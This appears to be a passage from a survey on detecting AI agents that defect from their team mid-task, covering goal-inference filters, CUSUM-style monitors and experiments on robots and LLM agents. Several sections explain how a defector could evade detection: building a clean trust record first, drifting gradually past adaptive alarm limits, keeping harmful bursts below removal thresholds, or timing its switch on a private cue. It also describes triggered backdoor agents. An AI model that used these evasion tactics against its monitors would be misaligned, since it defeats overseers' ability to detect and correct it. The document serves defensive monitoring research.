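$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g).$$

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this calculation as a model of how people understand one another's actions. It works even in situations where the observer has never seen the teammate, because a goal and a map are enough to calculate what a rational agent would do. But the observer has to solve a planning problem for every goal on the list.

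### The inertia of a fixed goal

The product above uses the same $g$ for every action, so it assumes that the goal never changes. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research on robots working with people makes this assumption.

The term "dynamic goal recognition" can be misleading here. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses it for problems in which the list of possible goals changes from one recognition problem to the next. In its example, the observer first asks which town a conference visitor is heading for, then which attraction in that town, and then which exhibition in the museum. The observer still has to explain each sequence of actions with a single goal. The benchmarks in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) keep this definition, so a method that does well on them may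 still fail when an agent changes goals partway through a sequence.

The running example shows how badly assuming a fixed goal can fail. Suppose the teammate cooperates for the first 200 steps of a longer task and then defects. The observer considers only two possibilities, that the teammate is loyal throughout or hostile throughout, and starts with even odds. The log-odds of hostility are then the sum of all the scores so far.

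1. Each cooperative step adds $-0.226$ on average, so after 200 steps the log-odds are about $-45$. The observer now gives odds of more than $10^{19}$ to one against hostility.
2. Each defecting step adds 0.311 on average. Returning to even odds takes $45.3/0.311 \approx 145$ defecting steps.

The delay before the observer reaches even odds is always about 73% of the number of steps before the defection. In a 200-step task, a teammate who defects after about step 116 would usually finish before then. This method has the same weakness as the whole-run average, because the two hypotheses are equally probable exactly when 22.6% of all actions so far have been unexpected.

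Bayes' rule works correctly here, but none of the hypotheses describes the true history, in which the agent is loyal and then hostile. The observer can therefore only become very confident in one wrong explanation and later, slowly, in another.

### A filter that lets the goal switch

The remedy is to let the goal change between steps. Let $b_t(g)$ be the observer's belief, after $t$ actions, that the current goal is $g$, and let $q(g \mid g')$ be the assumed chance that an agent with goal $g'$ has goal $g$ at the next step. Before each action, the observer predicts:

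$$\tilde b_t(g) = \sum_{g'} q(g \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g').$$

After the action, the observer weighs each goal by how well it explains what the agent did:

$$b_t(g) = \frac{\tilde b_t(g)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\sum_{h} \tilde b_t(h)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, h)}.$$

*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) uses a filter of this kind to follow moving targets. If the goal cannot change under $q$, the filter reduces to fixed-goal inference.

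Shiryaev's rule uses the same filter with two goals and no return. At each step, a loyal agent switches from the team's objective to the hostile one with probability $\rho$, and a hostile agent stays hostile. The prediction therefore moves a fraction $\rho$ of the belief in loyalty to hostility. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the second formula by the loyal probability of the action shows that the action affects the belief only through its likelihood ratio. Predicting and then correcting with this ratio are the two stages of Shiryaev's update, and his rule adds an alarm threshold. The update stays valid when the action probabilities depend on the situation, although Shiryaev's proof of optimality assumed independent observations.

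The filter needs far fewer steps than fixed-goal inference to detect the defection after step 200. As with Shiryaev's posterior, expected actions can't push the odds of hostility below about $2\rho$. At that level, the solution of $o = \tfrac{2}{3}(o + \rho)$, each prediction adds back what an expected action removes. With $\rho = 0.001$, the log-odds can't fall much below $\log 0.002 \approx -6.2$, however long the agent has acted loyally. Returning to even odds therefore takes about $6.2/0.311 \approx 20$ defecting steps instead of 145. After 2,000 loyal steps, the filter would still need about 20, while the fixed-goal observer would need more than 1,450.

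Longer lists of goals make the filter more useful than a simple detector. The observer can list several cooperative goals alongside several hostile ones, and raise the alarm only when the total belief in the hostile goals is high. An innocent change of plan then moves belief from one cooperative goal to another. But the beliefs sum to 1, so if the agent's real goal is missing from the list, the belief it would have received goes to whichever listed goals fit the agent's behavior least badly, and these may be cooperative.

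### Choosing the switching probability

A low $\rho$ makes the observer slow to accept a real switch. A high $\rho$ gives old evidence little weight, so ordinary slips look like defections. The table shows both effects in the running example, where each case starts from a long run of expected actions.

| $\rho$ | Belief in hostility before the switch | Defecting steps to even odds | Unexpected actions in a row that push belief above 50% |
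|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | about 27 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | about 20 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2% | about 12 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 22% | about 4 | 1 |

If a loyal teammate slips once in ten steps, an observer using $\rho = 0.1$ suspects defection after every slip. When $\rho$ is above $1/3$, even an expected action can't lower the odds of defection, and the observer eventually becomes certain that the teammate has defected, whatever the teammate does.

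If the filter also lets a hostile agent return to loyalty with the same probability, $\rho$, the belief in either goal lies between $\rho$ and $1 - \rho$ after each prediction. With $\rho = 0.25$, the odds of loyalty before the next action are at most 3 to 1, however long the agent has acted loyally. One unexpected action that favors the hostile goal by 4 to 1 is then enough to make that goal the more likely one.

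Small errors in $\rho$ matter little because the delay depends on its logarithm. In this example, a value ten times too low adds about 7 steps. But $\rho$ may have to be very small to match the real frequency of defection. If one teammate in 1,000 defects during a 200-step task, $\rho$ is about 0.000005, and reaching even odds takes about 37 steps. Innocent changes of plan are probably much more common, so $q$ should give them a higher probability than hostile ones. A constant $\rho$ also ignores that a defector may prefer some moments to others.

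### How people infer changing goals

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason as if goals can change. Their participants watched animated dots, introduced as intelligent aliens, move through a small maze with three marked destinations. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap the alien could pass through. In the first experiment, 16 people saw part of a path and rated how probable each destination was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated which destination the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it.

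The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In M1, the agent has one fixed goal. In M2, its goal can change, and in M3, it keeps one final goal but can have a subgoal on the way. H uses only the last move, which is equivalent to M2 with a switching probability of 1. The table gives the correlations with people's judgments, including those from a third experiment on predicting new routes.

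| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in retrospect | New routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

H does nearly as well as M2 in the first column because most of the paths pointed clearly at one destination. The models differed mainly on a few paths where recent and older evidence conflicted. In one, the alien went around the wall although the gap offered a shorter route to B. Its next moves suited A and B equally well, but people rated A almost twice as probable, because an alien heading for B should have used the gap. H no longer took the detour into account and gave A and B about equal probability. When the alien then turned clearly towards B, people's ratings switched to B at once, as did M2's, while M1 still gave A the higher probability.

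M1 and M3 failed on the retrospective judgments for a simpler reason. Both explain the whole path with one final goal, so their inferred goal was the same at every point, while people's judgments varied along the path.

The best-fitting switching probability for M2 was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. These values describe how people weighed the evidence on paths of at most 16 moves, so they are a poor guide to how often real teammates defect. The instructions may also have affected these values. In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go, and the best-fitting $\beta$ fell from 2.0 to 0.5. The correlations measure agreement with people and can't show whether people were right, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and there were no real goal changes to check the judgments against.

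The retrospective calculation would suit an audit of a finished task, because later actions can reveal the purpose of an earlier, ambiguous one. If the filter allows the agent to switch back, an auditor can also look for a hostile period that ended before the task did. With a chance of 0.001 for each switch, the hostile period must provide about 13.8 units of evidence to outweigh the two switches. In the running example, this takes about 44 defecting steps.

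### Explaining a detour

Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go. She may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to her next destination. Or she may be behaving erratically. M2 represents the first explanation as a switch of goal, M3 represents the second as a subgoal, and any of the models can represent the third with a low $\beta$.

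A worked example shows how an observer could choose between them. Suppose a delivery robot is taking a part to a workshop. It moves ten squares along a corridor to a junction, where the workshop lies straight ahead. There it turns into a side corridor and moves four squares, stopping level with a storeroom door. Further along the side corridor is an exit. The observer considers three explanations:

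- **Errand.** The robot has to call at the storeroom before going to the workshop. About 5% of robots have such an errand.
- **Changed goal.** The robot now means to leave the building with the part. The chance of this switch is 0.001 per step.
- **Unreliable robot.** The robot still wants to reach the workshop but has $\beta = 0.5$ instead of the usual 2. About 10% of robots are like this.

A wrong move wastes two steps, counting the move back. In a corridor, a robot therefore moves the right way 98% of the time if $\beta = 2$ and 73% of the time if $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows the observer's beliefs after the fourth square and after one more move.

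| Explanation | After four squares | Next move is towards the exit | Next move is back to the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errand | 84% | 9% | 99.6% |
| Changed goal | 16% | 91% | 0.3% |
| Unreliable robot | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

Unreliability is a poor explanation for the detour. Even an unreliable robot has only a 0.4% chance of making those four wrong moves in a row, and it would probably also have reversed somewhere in the first ten squares.

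The errand and the changed goal predict the four moves equally well, so the detour doesn't change their relative odds from the prior. The switch may also have happened before the turn, since the route to the exit begins along the same corridor. The two explanations first predict different moves at the storeroom door, where a single move shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 55. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls states like this, where the policies for different goals prescribe different actions, "critical decision points".

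The example assumes that the errand is harmless. If the robot went to the storeroom to steal something, it would also turn back towards the workshop, and the observer would wrongly clear it.

In the third experiment by Baker and colleagues, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips to the same destination and then judged which route it would take from a new starting point. The more often the alien passed through the same out-of-the-way square from different starting points, the more people expected it to go there again. They drew no such conclusion when a wall explained the detour, or when the trips had no midpoint in common. M3 matched these judgments closely. M1 always predicted the direct route, while M2 treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes. An observer with records of earlier tasks could use the same test, because a teammate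 that makes the same detour on every task probably hasn't just defected.

Noise is harder to distinguish from a switch when $\beta$ is unknown. Yin and colleagues simulated 500 moving targets that chose a new destination from a list of 45 every 30 to 100 steps, and whose reliability also varied. A filter with a fixed goal and a fixed $\beta$ gave the true destination a probability of 0.17 on average. Letting that filter learn $\beta$ didn't help (0.16), because it couldn't separate a change of destination from erratic movement. Allowing the goal to switch raised the figure to 0.31, and doing both raised it to 0.34. An observer who can make only one of these improvements should therefore model goal switches.

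A detour can also come from limited planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only a few moves ahead, act, and then plan again. Its method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and partial plan, and extends a guessed plan only when it runs out or no longer matches what the agent does. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent walks towards a gem, finds that it needs a second key and goes back for it. The method attributes the return to a failure to plan far enough ahead.

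On ten paths, six of which showed poor or failed plans, the method's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for another method that attributed errors to random actions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people readily accept poor planning as an explanation. The method assumes the agent's goal is fixed at the start, so it would have to attribute a real defection to poor planning or to a goal that was hostile all along.

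### Recovering switches from recorded behaviour

Ghose and colleagues detect a change of goal without calculating its probability. Their robot helps a person cook one of 30 recipes and keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. The robot adds each new action to every subset. If no subset then fits any known recipe, it concludes that the person has switched and searches their past actions for ones that are still useful for the new dish. In simulations covering all 870 pairs of first and second recipes, the robot stopped making wrong guesses earlier than a switching-goal filter did. It also chose its own actions to make the person's next move more revealing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the detection method.

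In a demonstration with one of the researchers, the cook switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait. Both need fruit and yogurt, so the robot's filter detected the switch only at the last step, when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender. A defector would be just as hard to detect if its new objective required most of the same actions as the team's.

Other methods analyse finished records to recover the rewards an agent pursued and when they changed. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the ambiguity grows if the reward may change at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this ambiguity by looking for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval as long as one constant reward can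 explain the agent's policy. They proved that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time.

The method needs an enormous amount of data. In tests on a small grid, where the agent switched goals five times in 50 steps, the method found all five switches when given the agent's exact policy or 8 million recorded runs. With 1 million runs it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only about one. It never found more switches than there were. Needing so much data is a serious limitation for detecting defection, because the observer usually has one run, and missed switches favour the defector.

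A constant switching probability also assumes that switches don't depend on the agent's history, although an agent may give up a goal because of what has happened to it. Some earlier methods add recent states to the description of the current one, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In a maze with 127 locations, there are 16,129 possible histories of two locations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network that summarises the history as it processes the record. At each step, the network assigns a weight to each possible goal. The full method, PRISM, multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of the observed action under that goal, as in the filter's second formula. It then alternates between improving the network and re-estimating the reward for each goal.

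Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that became "frustrated". Each encounter with a barrier raised the agent's chance of abandoning its goal by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. The probability that PRISM assigned to a goal switch followed the agent's hidden frustration level, and PRISM predicted held-out behaviour slightly better than a model with memoryless switching.

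They then applied it to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze, where it identified three goals: reaching water, going home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method with a fixed history window. Part of this advantage may be artificial, because the network's input at each step included the action it had to predict.

The third test used recordings of people operating a robot arm. Without any labels, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These are phases of one honest job, and a monitor that treated every change of inferred goal as suspicious would raise an alarm at each of them. The fit also kept improving as the researchers allowed more goals, up to six, the most they tried, although with five or more the segments became too short to interpret.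 An observer therefore can't determine how many goals an agent has from better prediction alone.

PRISM needs the complete record before it begins, so it can't monitor a teammate during a task. Sheng and colleagues tried a variant with explicit switching probabilities, which would allow step-by-step filtering. The variant predicted behaviour about as well as PRISM, but the rewards it recovered were harder to interpret.

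## What tests on teams and AI agents have found

Few experiments make an agent turn against its team partway through a task, and fewer measure how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. Most test a related change, such as a partner switching plans, a task's rewards changing, or a language model starting to make mistakes. These tests still show how detectors perform when nobody knows the exact action probabilities before and after a change.

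### Robots that turn late

In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, a group of robots spreads out to watch an area. Each robot moves towards the middle of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot, and its neighbours adjust. A robot that heads for a particular spot therefore drives the others away and can end up as the only one watching that spot.

The researchers programmed five versions of this attack. A "brute force" robot drives straight to the spot. Two "Weibull" robots give the spot extra weight from the start whenever they choose where to go, one more than the other. A "spoofing" robot also drives straight there but reports false, normal-looking positions until it arrives. The "sneaky" robot behaves normally until it is close to the position a loyal robot would take, then moves towards the spot in small steps. Its program contains the hostile target from the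 beginning, but its behaviour changes partway through, so it tests defection as an observer would see it.

The detector uses a neural network, trained on 350 simulated tasks with only loyal robots, to estimate how probable each movement is given the robot's surroundings. The detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all of a robot's movements so far and flags the robot if the average is below a threshold. With a threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of loyal robots, it caught at least 80% of each kind of attacker in 1,000 simulated runs per kind. Another 206 runs with physical robots gave slightly worse results. The researchers report the share of attackers flagged at each step but no detection delay.

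The running example shows why averaging is a poor way to catch an agent that defects partway through a task. Under loyal behaviour, an expected action has a log-probability of −0.11 and an unexpected one −2.30, so the average depends only on the share of unexpected actions, and the detector is equivalent to the whole-run average. With a cutoff at 25% unexpected actions, it would take about 30 steps to raise an alarm after a teammate defected at step 31, while CUSUM would take about 16. The simulated tasks lasted at most 50 steps, so the averaging detector's alarm would come after the task had ended.

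An observer who has only a model of loyal behaviour can still use a statistic that resets. The surprise of an action is minus its log-probability under loyal behaviour. The observer adds up the surprise, subtracts an allowance $k$ at each step and keeps the sum from falling below zero:

$$S_n = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{n-1} - \log f_0(X_n) - k\bigr).$$

In the running example, surprise averages 0.33 per step before the defection and 0.98 after it. With $k = 0.65$, halfway between them, an unexpected action adds 1.65 and an expected one subtracts 0.55. Three expected actions therefore cancel one unexpected action, which is close to CUSUM's ratio of 3.4. The observer still has to choose $k$, which means roughly guessing how surprising a defector's actions will be.

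Averaging also lets a robot get an alarm withdrawn, as one of the aggressive Weibull robots did. In the running example, a teammate who begins with four unexpected actions returns to the 25% cutoff after 12 expected ones.

With a threshold of 5.45, CUSUM would raise the alarm at the fourth unexpected action. Its sum would also fall afterwards, reaching zero after 14 expected actions, so the reset doesn't preserve evidence of early misbehaviour. The alarm lasts because a stopping rule treats the first alarm as final. An averaging detector could use the same rule, but it would then flag more loyal robots, because an average over the first few movements fluctuates a lot.

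The detector caught 88% of the aggressive Weibull robots and 96% of those that reached their target, so some of the attackers it missed may have been harmless.

The spoofing robot is unusual because its reported path contains only one abnormal movement, the jump from its last false position to its real one. This made a rule that counted improbable movements unsuitable for catching it. The average worked better in simulation because a long jump is so improbable that it outweighs many normal movements. The physical robots had less space, so the jumps were shorter and the average sometimes missed them. A threshold on single movements caught most of these robots, but in the longer simulated tasks it also flagged many loyal ones.

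### Partners that switch between known policies

Detectors that reset at zero already existed in research on multi-agent learning. In 2018, Everett and Roberts proposed the Switching Agent Model, which keeps a running error between another agent's actions and its assumed policy, and flags a switch when the error exceeds a threshold. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) write in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that the model suited agents that always take the same action in a given state, and that it didn't specify how the error should decay or which policy to assume next.

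Their own method, OPS-DeMo, fills these gaps. It keeps a library of policies the other agent might follow and a running error for each. If a policy gave the latest action a probability of $p$, its error grows by $1 - p$ and shrinks by a decay

$$d = \alpha\, e_{\text{follow}} + (1 - \alpha)\, e_{\text{random}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{follow}}$ is the average error of an agent that follows the policy, $e_{\text{random}}$ is the average error of one that chooses actions at random, and $\alpha$ is a strictness setting (not a false alarm probability). The error can't fall below zero or rise above the threshold. When the error for the assumed policy reaches the threshold, the method switches to the policy with the smallest error.

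In the running example, $e_{\text{follow}}$ is 0.18 for a loyal teammate and, with two possible actions, $e_{\text{random}}$ is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the loyal policy's running error tends to fall by 0.064 per step while the teammate is loyal and to rise by 0.176 per step after it defects. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the rise is about a third faster, at 0.237, but the fall shrinks to 0.003. A fall that small offsets almost none of the chance increases in error while the teammate is loyal, so false alarms become much more common at the same threshold.

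Mridul and colleagues tested settings from 0.8 to 0.99 on two predators that chase two moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid. One predator switches its target every 100 steps, and the other has to adapt. Stricter settings identified the current target more accurately, though the researchers warn that such settings can also react to noise. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the adapting predator earned an average reward of 90.0 per episode, compared with 60.1 for one trained without switch detection.

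This change of plan was innocent because both targets served the team. Like the copycat watching the robot arm, the adapting predator followed an honest agent and knew how that agent would pursue each target. The paper plots how the running errors respond to a switch but gives no average delay or false alarm rate. The higher reward shows that detecting a switch can help a partner adapt, but adapting is easier than correctly accusing a partner of defecting.

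*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that, in a game of grid soccer, detection time was inversely proportional to the square of the size of a player's deviation, so halving the deviation quadrupled the time. The theory of detection delay predicts this because the KL divergence between the normal and deviating policies grows with the square of the deviation.

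### Changes in the shared task

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva monitored a whole team's rewards instead of one agent's actions. They tested two changes, moving a reward and changing the colours of landmarks. Neither was a defection, because both agents kept learning to maximise their shared reward.

Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), processes the team's total reward after each episode in three stages:

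1. It averages the rewards of the last eight episodes.
2. It calculates a running variance, which becomes large when this average moves abruptly.
3. It compares the last ten values of the variance with earlier ones, using a statistical test for a difference between two distributions.

The test usually missed the change when applied directly to the rewards, and its two detections took thousands of episodes. A competing method that averaged the rewards but did not use the variance had mean delays of 104 episodes for the moved reward and 52 for the new colours, compared with about 250 and 260 for PPR.

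The shorter delays are misleading. The rival detector without the variance stage raised about 300 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. A detector raising alarms at random at this rate would also take about 67 episodes to raise one after the change. The rival raised about the same number of alarms in the 20,000 episodes after the change, so there is little evidence that it responded to the change.

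PPR raised only eight to eleven false alarms before the change, or roughly one every 2,000 episodes. Random alarms at that rate would be unlikely to come within 250 episodes of the change consistently across runs, so PPR probably detected it. But the delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 196 episodes for the moved reward.

The next table shows how PPR's results changed with its settings when the landmarks had new colours. The weight sets how much the latest change in the average affects the running variance.

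| Episodes averaged | Weight | Mean delay | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (chosen) | 0.67 | 262 episodes | 8 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 674 episodes | 21 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1,100 episodes | 8 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 142 episodes | 44 |
| 8 | 1.00 | no detection in 3 runs | 0 |

Lowering the weight shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, as usual. Averaging over either fewer or more episodes lengthened the delay, though this may be noise, as each row comes from the same three runs. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also used those runs for their main result on the colour change, so the chosen setting may look better than it is. The test with the moved reward used three other runs and gave a similar delay, which is more reassuring.

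Even a reliable version of PPR would be too slow to detect a defection within a single task. It receives one number per episode, and each episode has 25 steps, so a delay of 250 episodes means more than 6,000 steps.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) reports much shorter delays for a CUSUM that learns its threshold as it runs, with a median of 9 steps and a 95th percentile of 17. The CUSUM monitored a whole group's norms for drift, though, and a single defector might hardly affect the group's average behaviour.

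### Failures in language-model agents

The largest test of CUSUM on AI agents, reported in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used 2,823 runs, some with deliberately introduced failures. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of its actions, such as which tools it uses. The monitor measures surprise by the size of the prediction error and adds it up as in the formula for $S_n$, with a separate sum for each of these three kinds of signal. It raises an alarm when the largest sum passes a threshold.

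Sudden changes of goal most resemble defection. The monitor caught 66% to 86% of them on four of the five datasets that included such changes. In an example run, the alarm came one step after the change. Every monitor that relied on step-by-step surprise missed slow goal drift, because each step was still easy to predict from the ones before it. The agents in these tests had no reason to hide a new goal, so a defector that tried to look normal would probably be harder to catch.

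Adding up evidence helped mainly when the agent kept running for a while after the failure began. In 1,002 runs with introduced failures, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was higher than that of a simpler detector without memory by 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained, and by 40 points when nine or more remained.

The same pattern was stronger in a collection of 1,882 runs from another project. The monitor caught 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining after onset and none of those with three or fewer. Only 7% of the failures had nine or more steps remaining, while 61% had three or fewer. Overall, the monitor detected about 5% of the failures at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, which is no better than flagging runs at random.

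False alarms were often more common than intended. In one test, the monitor flagged 17% of 63 healthy runs and caught 54% of failures. Simple checks that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of the failures and flagged none of the healthy runs. A monitor calibrated on one language model and used on another raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and could barely tell them from failures. It worked again after recalibration on the new model, which suggests that an observer can't assume two loyal agents have the same baseline.

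In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) treated the first false statement in a generated text as a change point. The test set had 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination. The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, including the probability the generating model assigned to it. Itkin set each detector's threshold to give a mean time to false alarm of 100 tokens, which makes the detectors' delays easier to compare than in most of the other studies.

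| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM replaces the log-likelihood ratio with the output of a recurrent neural network, which also takes earlier tokens into account. It has the shortest average delay in the table, but that average includes only the onsets it detected, and it missed three quarters of them all. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

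A mean time to false alarm of 100 tokens also allows many false alarms in texts of about 120 tokens. If false alarms came independently, about 70% of correct texts would trigger one. A false alarm can also cause a real onset to be missed, because Itkin counted an alarm before the onset as a miss. This probably explains why the learned CUSUM caught more onsets (32%) when the mean time to false alarm was 200 tokens.

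Itkin estimated a KL divergence of 3.5 per token, for which Lorden's law gives a delay of $\log 100 / 3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens, though this is only a rough guide at such a small $\gamma$. Itkin attributes much of the gap between this figure and the measured delay to the learned score, which extracts only 0.78 of evidence per token. Rescaling the score did not raise this rate, and adding measurements did not help either.

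Itkin also estimated why the learned CUSUM was faster than the linear detector. Of the 19 tokens saved, about 13 came from scoring single tokens better and about 4.5 from adding up the scores. The remaining two could be due to chance. A defection detector may likewise gain more from a better model of what loyal and hostile actions look like than from a better rule for accumulating evidence.

### Agents that first build trust

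A defector can use its cooperative steps to earn a good record. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *To trust or not to trust* that their trust system exposes such agents once they deviate. A separate language model reads each message in a team of agents, and small classifiers use the model's attention patterns to check for six kinds of fault, such as false statements and irrelevance. The system blocks faulty messages and removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries had faults.

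In experiments across 48 combinations of attack, dataset and team structure, this rule removed every malicious agent and no loyal ones. But the attacks had no cooperative phase, so the results don't support the claim about agents that first build trust. That claim appears in an appendix, with a footnote saying that it is only a discussion and leaving new attacks to future work.

The removal rule also makes the claim doubtful for short attacks. Suppose an agent sends one message per query and has a clean record when it defects. To remove the agent, the system has to flag 17 of the agent's last 20 messages. A burst of 16 harmful messages can't trigger removal unless the system has also wrongly flagged an earlier message. In the tests, the system typically flagged about 85% of harmful messages. At that rate, it would remove only about two in three defectors within 20 queries.

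The system does have two advantages against such an agent. It blocks most harmful messages individually, even if it doesn't remove the sender. And because it looks back only 20 queries, an agent gains nothing from a clean record longer than that.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of coding agents in which some members behaved well until certain prompts triggered them to insert harmful instructions or code. The researchers mixed these prompts with ordinary tasks at a ratio of one to five. The prompts came at random points, so the agents did not choose when to defect. The paper's defence system reached success rates above 86%. The researchers measured how many attacks it blocked, how many ordinary tasks succeeded and how many it wrongly flagged, but not detection delay.

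Their trust score can still reward a long clean record. Each safe interaction adds 1 to a positive count, and each unsafe one adds a penalty $\Psi$ to a negative count (ignoring extra weight for critical tasks). Trust is the positive count's share of the total, and the system isolates an agent whose trust falls below 0.3. After $n$ safe interactions, ignoring the starting counts, this takes more than

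$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{n}{\Psi} \approx \frac{2.3\,n}{\Psi}$$

unsafe ones. The paper says only that $\Psi$ is much larger than 1. If it were 20, a single unsafe interaction would be enough after eight safe ones, but after 200 safe ones it would take 24. The heavy penalty shortens the delay, but the delay still grows in proportion to the loyal record, as it does for a whole-run average.

*DART* (2026) reports a detection delay for an agent that turns hostile at a known time. In a simulation of 150 rounds, the attacks began at round 30, and the system quarantined a persistent attacker at round 32. This speed depended on independently checking the output of every completed task, which provides much stronger evidence than an unexpected action does. Because the checks required completed work, the system could respond only after a task was finished.

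A defector can also change its behaviour gradually. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) found that when alarm limits adapt to recent behaviour, a gradual defector can gain a large influence over the other agents undetected. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline adapts, but a fixed baseline causes false alarms when the environment changes for reasons unrelated to defection.

### What the tests leave out

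The table shows which tests included a defection and whether they measured the delay.

| Study | What changed | Did an agent defect partway? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* | A robot began to creep towards a hostile target | Yes, the "sneaky" robot | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | A trigger set off harmful behaviour | Yes, but only on triggered tasks | Not reported |
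| *DART* | Attacks began at round 30 | Yes, between tasks | 2 rounds |
| He and colleagues | Nothing, as the agents were hostile throughout | No | Not reported |
| Mridul and colleagues | A partner chose another target | No | Not reported |
| Saberi Khomami and Vassileva | The reward or the landmark colours | No | About 250 episodes |
| *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* | An agent began to fail | No | One step in example runs |
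| Itkin | A text began to contain false statements | No | 11.5 tokens when caught |

These delays can't be ranked, because a round, an episode and a token are very different amounts of activity. The studies also measure false alarms differently, for instance per loyal robot, per healthy run or per token. Only Itkin compared detectors at the same mean time to false alarm, as the theory of quickest detection requires.

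In the three tests with a defection, the researchers' program set when the agent defected. None of these agents watched the detector to choose when to defect. The sneaky robot came closest, since it waited until small steps would look normal, but it followed a fixed rule that didn't adapt to the detector's threshold.

A more informative test would have an agent cooperate for a varying number of steps before it defects, and include many runs in which it never defects. The researchers would set each detector to the same false alarm rate, then measure how long it takes to detect defections and how many it misses. They could then repeat the test with an agent that knows the detection rule and chooses when to defect.

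## When a defector would choose to switch

A teammate that chooses when to defect can first consider what it would gain and perhaps observe the detector. The right detection rule depends partly on what determines the change point.

### Chance, trigger or choice

A change can come by chance, with the same small risk at every step, as in Shiryaev's model. Something in the environment can trigger it, such as a file that contains hostile instructions. Or the agent can decide on it. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, fits all of these into one description. Let $c_t$ be the probability, given the record up to step $t$, that step $t$ is the last cooperative one. It splits into two factors:

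$$c_t = \bar c_t \, h_t.$$

Here $\bar c_t$ is the overall chance that the change comes right after step $t$, and $h_t$ raises or lowers this chance according to the record. $h_t$ averages 1 over all loyal records. If it equals 1 for every record, the timing does not depend on what the observer has seen. The classical criteria rest on different assumptions about the two factors.

| How the change point arises | What the observer assumes | Fitting criterion |
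|---|---|---|
| By chance, at a known rate | $\bar c_t$ known, $h_t = 1$ | Shiryaev's |
| By chance, at an unknown rate | $\bar c_t$ unknown, $h_t = 1$ | Pollak's |
| By a choice that may depend on the record | both unknown | Lorden's |
| By a trigger that the observer can see | both unknown, but changes come only at triggers | Lorden's, restricted to the triggers |

Moustakides answers the objection that Lorden's criterion is too pessimistic by arguing that Pollak's criterion is no substitute, because it assumes that the timing of the change does not depend on the record. A defector that waits until it has received a password breaks that assumption. Moustakides also warns that simulations with arbitrarily placed changes favour rules built on the same assumption. Halme and Koivunen's simulations, in which Shiryaev–Roberts detected later changes faster than CUSUM, are therefore weak evidence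 about defectors that choose when to switch.

Lorden's criterion isn't always necessary when an agent deliberately chooses when to switch. If the agent acts on a private cue that leaves no trace in the record, its timing looks random to the observer.

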